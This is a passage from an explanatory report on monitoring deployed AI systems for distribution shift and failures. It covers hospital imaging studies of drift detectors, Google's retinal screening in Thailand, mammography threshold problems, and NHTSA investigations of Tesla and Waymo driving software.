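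They then simulated changes in which the whole current window came from one group, and measured how often different tests detected the change. A classifier-based test trains a network to tell old images from new ones. If the network does better than guessing on images held back from training, the two windows differ. The table compares this test with an MMD test whose kernel is also learned. Both were trained on 1,000 images, and the columns give the number of further images used for the test itself.

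| Current window contains only | Classifier: 50 | 100 | 500 | MMD: 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other diseases, such as glaucoma | 97% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 72% | 84% | 93% | 34% | 35% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 100% | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% | 9% | 12% | 18% |

A rate near 5% is no better than the false alarm rate, so the classifier-based test did not detect the change to female patients. With 30,000 training images, its detection rate reached 79%, although human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Detecting images too poor to interpret was easy and took about 150 images from each window, including those used for training.

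These are best-case figures for changes in the patient mix, because a real clinic rarely switches to a single group overnight. When Koch and colleagues made the quality change milder, all the tests detected it less often. The classifier-based test also needs new images to train on before it can be used.

One of the changes that the tests detected most easily was an increase in patients with other diseases. With this change, the retinopathy classifier would miss a smaller share of the people who need a referral, but wrongly refer a slightly larger share of those who don't. Its sensitivity was 82% among patients with other diseases and 58% among the rest, while its specificity was 96% and 98%, respectively.

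### Prevalence shift or covariate shift

After an alarm, a hospital needs to know what kind of change has happened, because the remedies differ. Under prevalence shift, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. Adjusting the model's output probabilities often corrects for this. Under covariate shift, caused for example by a new scanner, the same adjustment can make the probabilities worse. The hospital would have to correct the images or retrain the model instead.

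Roschewitz and colleagues found that output tests and feature tests respond to different changes. On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, output tests were best at detecting prevalence shift, while feature tests detected fewer than half of the cases on average. Feature tests were better at detecting covariate shift. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25% of changes in scanner mix, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The output test detected changes in the sex ratio on chest X-rays less than 5% of the time. Running both tests together worked best overall.

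To identify the shift, their method first uses the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new images. It then resamples the reference images to match that estimate and repeats the feature test. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the alarm to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. In that case the method also repeats the output test, and if matching the prevalence has removed a difference there, it attributes the alarm to both kinds of shift.

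With 500 test images, the method identified 85% of prevalence shifts. It also identified 89% of changes in scanner or image source, using 250 exams for mammography. Mixed shifts were harder, with an average accuracy of 85% from 1,000 images and only 75% to 77% on PadChest, the Spanish chest X-ray collection. Roschewitz and colleagues created these shifts by resampling public collections, so the appearance of the disease never changed. COVID-19 would have been harder because it changed how common the known findings were and added a disease that the classifier had no label for. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since it counts both as covariate shift.

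### Alarms when no output has changed

Badea and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether an alarm is any indication of harm. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as brightness, blur and rotation, at three strengths each. They ran two public classifiers on the altered images, then applied one MMD test to the classifiers' internal representations and another to their outputs.

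They also built a change that by design could not affect any output. The last layer of each classifier computes its logits from the representation h by a linear formula:

logits = W h + b

Adding a vector δ to the representation h leaves every logit the same if W δ = 0. Because h has 1,024 numbers and only 11 of the layer's 18 outputs are active, there are 1,013 independent directions for such vectors. Badea and colleagues added vectors of this kind at three strengths for each classifier, which gave six cases.

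The original classifiers had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. They kept these classifiers, disclosed the decision, and repeated the experiment with two better ones (0.765 and 0.772). The table shows the number of alarms for both pairs.

| Change | Original pair: representation | Outputs | Better pair: representation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
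| 30 image alterations | 58 of 60 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Changes that leave every output untouched | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| None | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The six representation alarms were correct, because the representations had changed, but no patient would have received a different result. This follows from the formula, regardless of how good the classifiers are. This part of the experiment does not show how often such changes occur in a hospital, because Badea and colleagues moved the representations directly, and no real scanner changes them in only harmless directions. In the 30 image alterations, about 87% of the movement (measured as squared distance) was in directions irrelevant to the five findings they studied. The other 13% or so could affect the results, and this share is over 25 times what a random direction would give.

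An output test can detect changes that a representation test misses. When Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the outputs of the better pair, the output test detected all four of the larger shifts, while the representation test detected none of the six. A hospital that monitored only representations could therefore get alarms about harmless changes and miss a change in the results.

Badea and colleagues also checked which measurements predicted how much the model's performance worsened. One measure of performance was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. For kinds of alteration held back from the fitting, the change in average predicted probability predicted the rise in Brier score with an average error of 0.007. Always guessing the average rise gave an error of 0.015, and the representation measures did no better. The representation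 test's statistic was the best predictor of losses in AUROC, while the average probability was worse than guessing. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error it cares about before choosing a monitor.

All 30 alterations were simulated and many were mild, so the 97% and 52% figures do not estimate how often these tests would raise alarms in a hospital. Real changes in scanners, patients and disease might give different percentages.

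### What an alarm should lead to

Kore and colleagues argue that an alarm should trigger a re-evaluation of the model. Correct diagnoses may arrive weeks after the scan, and paying radiologists to label images continuously is expensive, so a hospital could save the labelling for when the images have changed. A drift alarm can also show that an existing audit is out of date. In an example adapted from theirs, a program's alerts are wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, finding an error rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of its patients, the true rate rises to 19%, but an audit with the old mix would still give 11%.

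Koch and colleagues take a similar view when discussing European law, which requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale. An alarm would start an investigation into the cause and possible consequences, and not every shift would need correcting.

The opposing view is that an alarm is useful only if it is tied to harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's average error excessively, and controls the rate of false alarms under that definition. This avoids alarms like the six above. But the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can delay the response to a sudden failure. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 300 days and 20% for the next 30, the running average rises only to 10.9%. Any monitor of this kind also needs an estimate of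 the errors, but the reason for testing the images was the lack of timely diagnoses to measure those errors.

The choice depends largely on what the hospital does after an alarm. If a radiologist labels 200 images after each one, the 2.6 false alarms a year from a weekly test would require 520 labels, or ten a week. That is manageable, but the hospital could also label ten images every week without any drift test and measure the error directly, though more slowly. If each alarm instead took the model out of use, two or three false alarms a year would be hard to justify. The evidence from Boston and from Badea and colleagues supports using an alarm as a reason to check the model, but gives little support for switching it off because of an alarm alone.

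Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanner settings, the image processing and the source of the images if only the representations have changed. They recommend considering recalibrating or withdrawing the model only if its outputs have shifted too, later diagnoses show that it is making more errors, or a rule set in advance calls for it.

Simple counts can catch failures that tests on images can't. At the Mayo Clinic, weekly counts for two programs fell to zero. In one case, the software had stopped sending scans to the program because a text label on them had changed, so a two-sample test would have had no new images to compare.

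Monitoring many outputs separately brings back the problem of repeated tests. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images from two British hospital trusts. They used CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, to track how often each product reported each finding. Each of the 40 findings across the two products had one chart for increases and one for decreases, and each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. These 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average by chance alone. They gave four signals at one trust, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some may be false. They could not repeat the analysis at the other trust because the platform kept the raw monitoring data for only 30 days.

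## Detectors checked on clinical systems in routine use

Most of the models in the earlier hospital tests were built for those experiments. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) instead audited a program that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already deployed to outline the liver on CT scans. They compared six ways of detecting a bad outline. They ran the detectors on stored scans, so no alarm reached a doctor. But the scans came from ordinary clinical work, and nobody had added artificial defects or selected patients for being unusual.

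### The scans and the readers

Doctors use liver outlines to measure the liver's volume and plan surgery. Bennett and colleagues tested the detectors on 400 scans from MD Anderson's own records and 100 from patients scanned at 69 outside sites in seven countries, with one scan per patient. They used another 400 internal scans to set the alarm thresholds.

Two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology scored every test outline from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant that fewer than 10% of the liver's slices needed editing, and a score of 3 or lower meant that the outline needed major editing. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of the three raters scored it 3 or lower. The program failed on 13 of the internal scans and 5 of the external ones.

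Before sampling, Bennett and colleagues removed scans that showed only part of the liver, had the wrong orientation or were not of diagnostic quality. The audit therefore covers only bad outlines on suitable scans, although a hospital would also want a detector to stop the unsuitable ones.

### Agreement between five outlines

Three of the detectors rely on the network's confidence: maximum softmax probability, energy, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax step to make the probabilities less extreme. The other three compare the predictions of the five networks that make up the program, which were trained on overlapping parts of the same data. The program already runs all five on every scan and combines their predictions, so comparing them adds very little computation.

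Ensembling measures the five networks' uncertainty at each voxel. Pairwise DSC averages the Dice scores of the ten possible pairs of outlines. Dice depends on volume, and most of a liver's volume is in the middle, where the networks easily agree. If one network left a 30 ml tip off a 1,500 ml liver, for example, its Dice score with a complete outline would still be 0.99.

Bennett and colleagues therefore introduced Pairwise Surface DSC, which compares only the surfaces. For two outlines A and B:

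agreement(A, B) = (points on A within 2 mm of B + points on B within 2 mm of A) / (all points on both surfaces)

The OOD score is 1 minus the average agreement over the ten pairs. At the alarm threshold of 0.0033, the detector flags a scan when, on average, more than about one surface point in 300 lies over 2 mm from the other outline. All six detectors perform a form of failure detection and do not measure whether the scan itself is unusual, unlike the feature distances in Woodland and colleagues' 2024 liver study.

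### Failures caught and false alarms

The false alarms in this table follow from the published specificities.

| Detector | Internal: caught, of 13 | False alarms, of 387 | AUROC | External: caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 | 77 | 0.64 | 2 | 46 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0.55 | 0 | 38 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 1 | 16 | 0.47 |
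| Ensembling | 10 | 143 | 0.78 | 5 | 44 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise DSC | 11 | 89 | 0.91 | 5 | 23 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 13 | 46 | 0.97 | 5 | 22 | 1.00 |

Pairwise Surface DSC caught every failure. Its specificity on the internal scans was 88%, so it also wrongly flagged about 46 of the 387 good outlines. Of its roughly 59 alarms on those scans, 13 (22%) were real failures.

This is a good result for a research project that needs thousands of liver outlines, because someone could check 15% of them and find nearly all the bad ones. The benefit is smaller if a doctor already checks every outline before surgery, since the alarm would then mainly show the doctor where to look more closely.

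The confidence scores performed poorly, as they had in OpenMIBOOD. The energy score detected none of the five external failures and performed worse than chance on the external scans.

### New scanners without worse outlines

The external scans came from 31 scanner models by six manufacturers, while the scans used to set the thresholds came from nine models by two. The outlines were just as good, with an average score of 4.49 on the external scans and 4.47 on the internal ones. The program failed mostly because of the patient's anatomy. Its most common error was to leave out part of an enlarged left lobe, and it also made errors on scans showing multiple cysts or metastases, or a swollen stomach. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar scanner would have raised many alarms here without addressing the main cause of failure.

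The average score is stronger evidence than the failure rate, because five failures in 100 scans are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

The change of scanners affected the detector. On the external scans, Pairwise Surface DSC wrongly flagged 23% of the good outlines, nearly twice the internal rate, and only 5 of its 27 alarms were correct. The five networks' outlines evidently differed slightly more on these scans but were no worse. A hospital that adopted the Houston threshold might have to check more outlines than Houston would.

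### How much 18 failures can prove

Bennett and colleagues conclude that automated failure detection is feasible for liver CT and that their method is a promising candidate for use. Their detector caught all 18 failures, but with so few cases, it could still miss up to 15% of such failures in the long run. The published confidence interval for its sensitivity, 1.00 to 1.00, doesn't reflect this uncertainty because they computed it by resampling the same scans, which included no missed failures.

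The scans used for setting thresholds give a less flattering picture. Bennett and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise Youden's J:

J = sensitivity − false alarm rate

The best J for Pairwise Surface DSC was 0.64 on those scans, which included 52 failures, compared with 0.88 on the internal test. If the false alarm rate was 12% in both, the detector caught only about 76% of the 52 failures.

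The likely reason is that one radiologist alone identified the 52 failures, which were 13% of the scans, while a majority vote decided the failures in the internal test. The same radiologist would have failed 10% of the internal test scans, or about 40, but the vote failed only 13. Outlines that two or three people reject are probably worse, and so easier to detect. Some of the 46 false alarms may also be outlines this radiologist would have rejected. The audit is therefore good evidence that the method finds clear failures, but weaker evidence that it finds everything a strict radiologist would want to correct.

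Setting the thresholds also takes a lot of manual checking. The radiologist had to check 400 outlines to find 52 failures. At the majority vote's 3% failure rate, finding that many would mean checking about 1,600 outlines. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that this checking is impractical at scale and that a hospital might have to repeat it whenever the model changes.

### A second opinion on brain haemorrhages

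Hospitals usually can't see the networks inside the programs they buy, so Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor that needs only a program's final answer. It checks a program, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five networks of their own for the same task on 18,370 public scans, and the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the program. They tested it on 2,919 stored scans from Stanford.

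| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong in 9% of the cases where all five networks agreed and 35% of the others, so agreement is a useful signal. But in almost a quarter of the program's 592 errors, all five networks made the same mistake, mostly on very faint haemorrhages or things that looked like haemorrhages. Fang and colleagues warn that agreement could give doctors false confidence in such cases.

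The totals add up only if the published "positive" and "negative" cases refer to the program's answers. On that reading, the program missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, and all the networks agreed with it in 117 of those misses.

In the proposed design, the radiologist would receive the alarm and then read the scan without relying on the program. If the program had answered "no haemorrhage", the alarm would appear only when all five networks disagreed. The published rates imply that this rule would catch only about a fifth of the missed haemorrhages. They also imply that about two-thirds of these alarms would be correct if 30% of patients had a haemorrhage, but only about a fifth if 5% did. Stanford's haemorrhage rates were about 35% for inpatients and 7% in the emergency department, so the same monitor could seem reliable on a ward but wasteful in emergency care. The test did not measure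 how radiologists would respond to the alarms, because it used stored scans and assumed that the radiologist would correct every flagged error.

Fang and colleagues write that all cleared radiology AI in clinical use is a black box and that no technique existed for monitoring it in real time. The maker of the haemorrhage program disclosed neither its training data nor its design, and the program outputs only a yes-or-no result and the suspicious slices. A radiologist using it can't tell whether it has any internal check for unfamiliar scans.

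### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Nurses in Thailand had to deal with a detector's decisions. Google supplied eleven clinics with a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched the nurses at work and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The fieldwork lasted eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

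Google's medical AI program rejected any photograph below a set quality. This check is narrower than OOD detection, since a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar disease could pass. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, reports that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

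Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed no disease and that the trip was unnecessary. Others lost time retaking or editing the photographs. Under the old system, a specialist elsewhere reviewed the photographs. This could take up to ten weeks, but not every patient with a poor photograph had to travel.

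If one bad photograph is enough for a referral, the share of images rejected also understates the share of patients affected. If each patient had one photograph taken per eye and a fifth of all photographs were rejected at random, 36% of patients would have at least one rejected. The real figure would be lower, because the same problem, such as a dark room, can spoil both of a patient's photographs.

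The gate may have been right to reject many of these images, since a guess from a blurred photograph could miss a disease that causes blindness, but the fallback for rejected images was weak. Google's team considered training nurses to judge borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) studied the program in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. This time, regional retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The program found 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease and the specialists 85%, with about the same specificity. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it does not show how many people travelled because the gate rejected their images.

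Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in the Thai study. If that range reflects differences between clinics, the same threshold led to a rejection rate almost five times as high at one clinic as at another. A single average would not show this difference to anyone planning staff and follow-up appointments.

### Breast screening after a change of machine

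A change in equipment can disrupt an AI program's results without triggering any alarm. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test on stored mammograms from the screening service in Aberdeen. After an upgrade to the mammography machines' software, a commercial AI program would have recalled three or four times as many women for further examination. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Resetting the program's threshold brought the recall rate back down.

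When the same service used a newer version of the program on live patients in 2023, staff avoided a repeat by pausing all changes to the machines. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,889 women. The machines' software may already have changed before the study began, and the vendor recommended resetting the threshold. The team kept the old threshold because they could not reset it in time, partly due to governance rules. The program flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. The difference could be due to chance or to the software.

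The program also had an input gate, which excluded 1,260 examinations, about one in ten, because they fell outside the program's intended use. Two human readers were already checking every mammogram, so these women received normal care and did not have to make another appointment. The gate therefore caused far less disruption than the one in Thailand.

The Aberdeen study also shows how experienced staff handle many false alarms. When the program flagged a mammogram that the human readers had passed, senior readers looked at it again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 alarms. Most reviews were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. These alarms concerned suspected cancer, and staff might have less patience with a warning that an image is merely unusual.

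In London, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) noticed a problem with Google's mammography program by monitoring its recall rate. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they describe running the program in the background at 12 sites, where it could not affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from about eight years earlier, and they wanted it to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader.

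| Screening service | Program, first two weeks | First reader | Program, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The research team received the warning and changed the thresholds after about two weeks, but afterwards only the first service met the target. The program still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the problem was mainly the threshold. A new machine may have been part of the cause. In older data, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The mix of patients had also changed.

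Recall rates can be calculated without diagnoses, and a large change in them is visible quickly. In the older data the program recalled 6.5% of women, or about 26 in 400, with a standard deviation of about 5. At a rate of 12% it would recall 48, more than four standard deviations higher. Each service screened 400 women in less than a week. Limits used in practice would have to be wider, because Kelly and colleagues saw large differences from week to week even with no known cause.

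Missed cancers on a new machine are harder to notice, because the program's recall rate may fall, which can look like an improvement. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial program on 22,673 stored Swiss mammograms. With the same threshold for all machines, the program flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens model but 5.0% of those from a Philips model. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that doctors had found on the Philips images, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two models.

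Separate thresholds reduced the misses on the Philips machine, but only to 8 of 33, even though Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they tested them on. They suggest that a screening service may have to stop using AI on some machines.

A much simpler check could warn staff before the recall rate moves. Every mammogram file records the machine's model and software version. Mackenzie and colleagues collected these records for 498 machines in the UK and found seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. A program that reads mammograms could withhold its result when nobody has tested its threshold on that combination of model and version, and leave the mammogram to human readers. This check would have caught the Aberdeen upgrade on the first day. It would also stop the program after harmless upgrades, so a service would need a quick way to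 clear them, such as running the program in the background on the next few hundred women's mammograms.

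## Road crashes, recalls and investigations

Outsiders can't run several detectors on a company's cars and count what each one misses, as Bennett and colleagues did with six detectors on the same liver scans. They depend mostly on official records, which in the United States come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA if an automated system was driving or assisting the driver. They also file a report for each recall, describing the defect in their own words. NHTSA's investigators can demand more data and publish a summary of their findings.

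These records can show that a car failed in a particular situation. They seldom include a detector's score, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how many failures went unreported. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counts 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. In a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla claimed that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which works out to about 6.4 billion miles a month. The crash rate would be one per 1.4 million miles if US drivers using driver assistance accounted for 5% of those miles, and one per 5.4 million if they accounted for 20%.

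Companies can also withhold their explanation of a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. A false alarm could make a car stop like that, but so could many other faults.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

NHTSA's most detailed investigation of a warning system concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. The system is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and to warn the driver.

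Recognising bad visibility is a narrower task than OOD detection. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train and test the detector, which suggests that the detector learns to recognise known conditions. NHTSA also calls these conditions relatively common. The case therefore tests whether a production car can recognise bad visibility that its developers expected, which should be easier than recognising something they did not expect.

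NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes and now has nine under review. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system meant to warn of weaknesses in Tesla's driving software, FSD, either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Investigators learned of further crashes of this kind from Tesla's replies, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

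The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. Even if it had prevented all three, nine crashes are so few that the true share of crashes it would prevent could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

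Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla says that FSD copes well with such conditions and makes driving safer. It has written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In April 2025 Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed this or in which cars. Tesla adds in smaller print on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous.

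A driver who is watching the road may still need a warning, because the driver can't see how much of the road the software fails to detect. Low sun, for example, may blind a camera while a person with sunglasses sees fairly well. Tesla could argue, with some force, that an attentive driver can see fog without being warned about it. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

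### The data NHTSA wants from Tesla

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its last step before closing an investigation or seeking a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by Electrek. The earlier stage covered 2.4 million.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for most of the measurements that researchers report for experimental monitors. It asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the conditions first come into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. For two versions of the detector, it requests the threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also requests the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

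With this information NHTSA could calculate the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate on Tesla's test data, and compare crashes with miles driven. The test data would still need to resemble ordinary driving, because a detector that recognises dense fog 95% of the time in tests might be far less reliable at recognising light haze, which drivers meet more often.

NHTSA also wants a list of every update since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking or slowing by FSD in poor visibility, and asks whether any of them caused more misses. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook it when it is correct. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons for the change and any tests of its effect on safety.

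Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of driving with cameras alone. The title suggests somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show how large the benefit was or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply and could ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answer confidential. The investigation appears to still be open, with no recall so far.

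### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with no driver to warn, so the cars themselves have to detect an unusual scene and then slow down, stop or request help from remote staff.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a construction zone by driving between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says these cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. Better detection might help with the recognition failures, but cars that were avoiding another hazard may have recognised the cones and driven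 between them anyway.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its cars' software in the second half of June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, give these zones higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another Waymo tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, and drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, found rolling roadblocks confusing when he first met one while driving, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

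California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy.

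According to Rivers's account of the recall documents, each recall covers all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a press figure of 3,871, but that is the number in the earlier construction-zone recall.

The autumn incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem, but not whether it helped. Waymo's filing for the earlier recall describes 13 entries on three days in spring, and the fleet grew by 16% between the two filings. To compare the periods, an outsider would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered in each, including those they handled correctly.

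The detectors of unknown objects tested on road benchmarks might not have helped much here, because traffic cones and police cars are familiar objects. A car can recognise every cone in a row without inferring that the lane behind them is closed. The police car was unusual in the way it moved and in what the officers wanted other drivers to do.

### Floods, police officers and school buses

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flooding on a road with a 40 mph speed limit but responded wrongly. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car slowed down after detecting water it might not be able to cross, but drove on. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the car ended up in a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather.

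Waymo's interim remedy for all 3,791 affected vehicles did not change that response. It used weather-based limits and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This can be safer than relying on a car to judge the depth of water, but it only works for hazards the company can predict, which excludes something like a mattress in the road.

The recall for manually directed traffic followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped after a hand signal. Here too, the car had noticed the unusual situation but responded wrongly, in this case when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

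In autumn 2025 Waymo cars also passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars were stopping or had already stopped for the bus, but moved off too early because their software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule against blocking priority vehicles was old, but a software release in August 2025 triggered the fault by changing how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

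The buses looked the same as before, so a detector that compares camera images with training data would have had nothing unusual to detect. The software had changed, and Waymo found the fault by investigating why its cars were passing buses more often. Staff in London similarly noticed a problem with a mammography program from its recall rate.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix in 3,067 cars to stop them from running school bus stop signs. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

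That is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while about nine months of school had passed since the fix by early November 2026. If the fix had left the monthly number of violations unchanged, more than 80% of them would have come after it. Even if the monthly number had fallen by three-quarters, slightly more than half would have.

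The later violations may not all have the same cause, either. In its first investigation, NHTSA also counted passing a bus just beginning to extend its stop arm, whereas the recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed and then moved off too early. The counts also vary by source. Waymo's filing lists 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, while the Austin school district alone knew of 20 illegal passes that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

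### Earlier crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 110 metres away. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". With every change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path.

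The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

To brake for Herzberg, the car only had to detect that something was moving into its path, even if it could not classify her. The repeated changes of label could also have served as a warning, as disagreement between networks does in an ensemble. But a better warning would not have been enough if the car still had to wait before acting on it.

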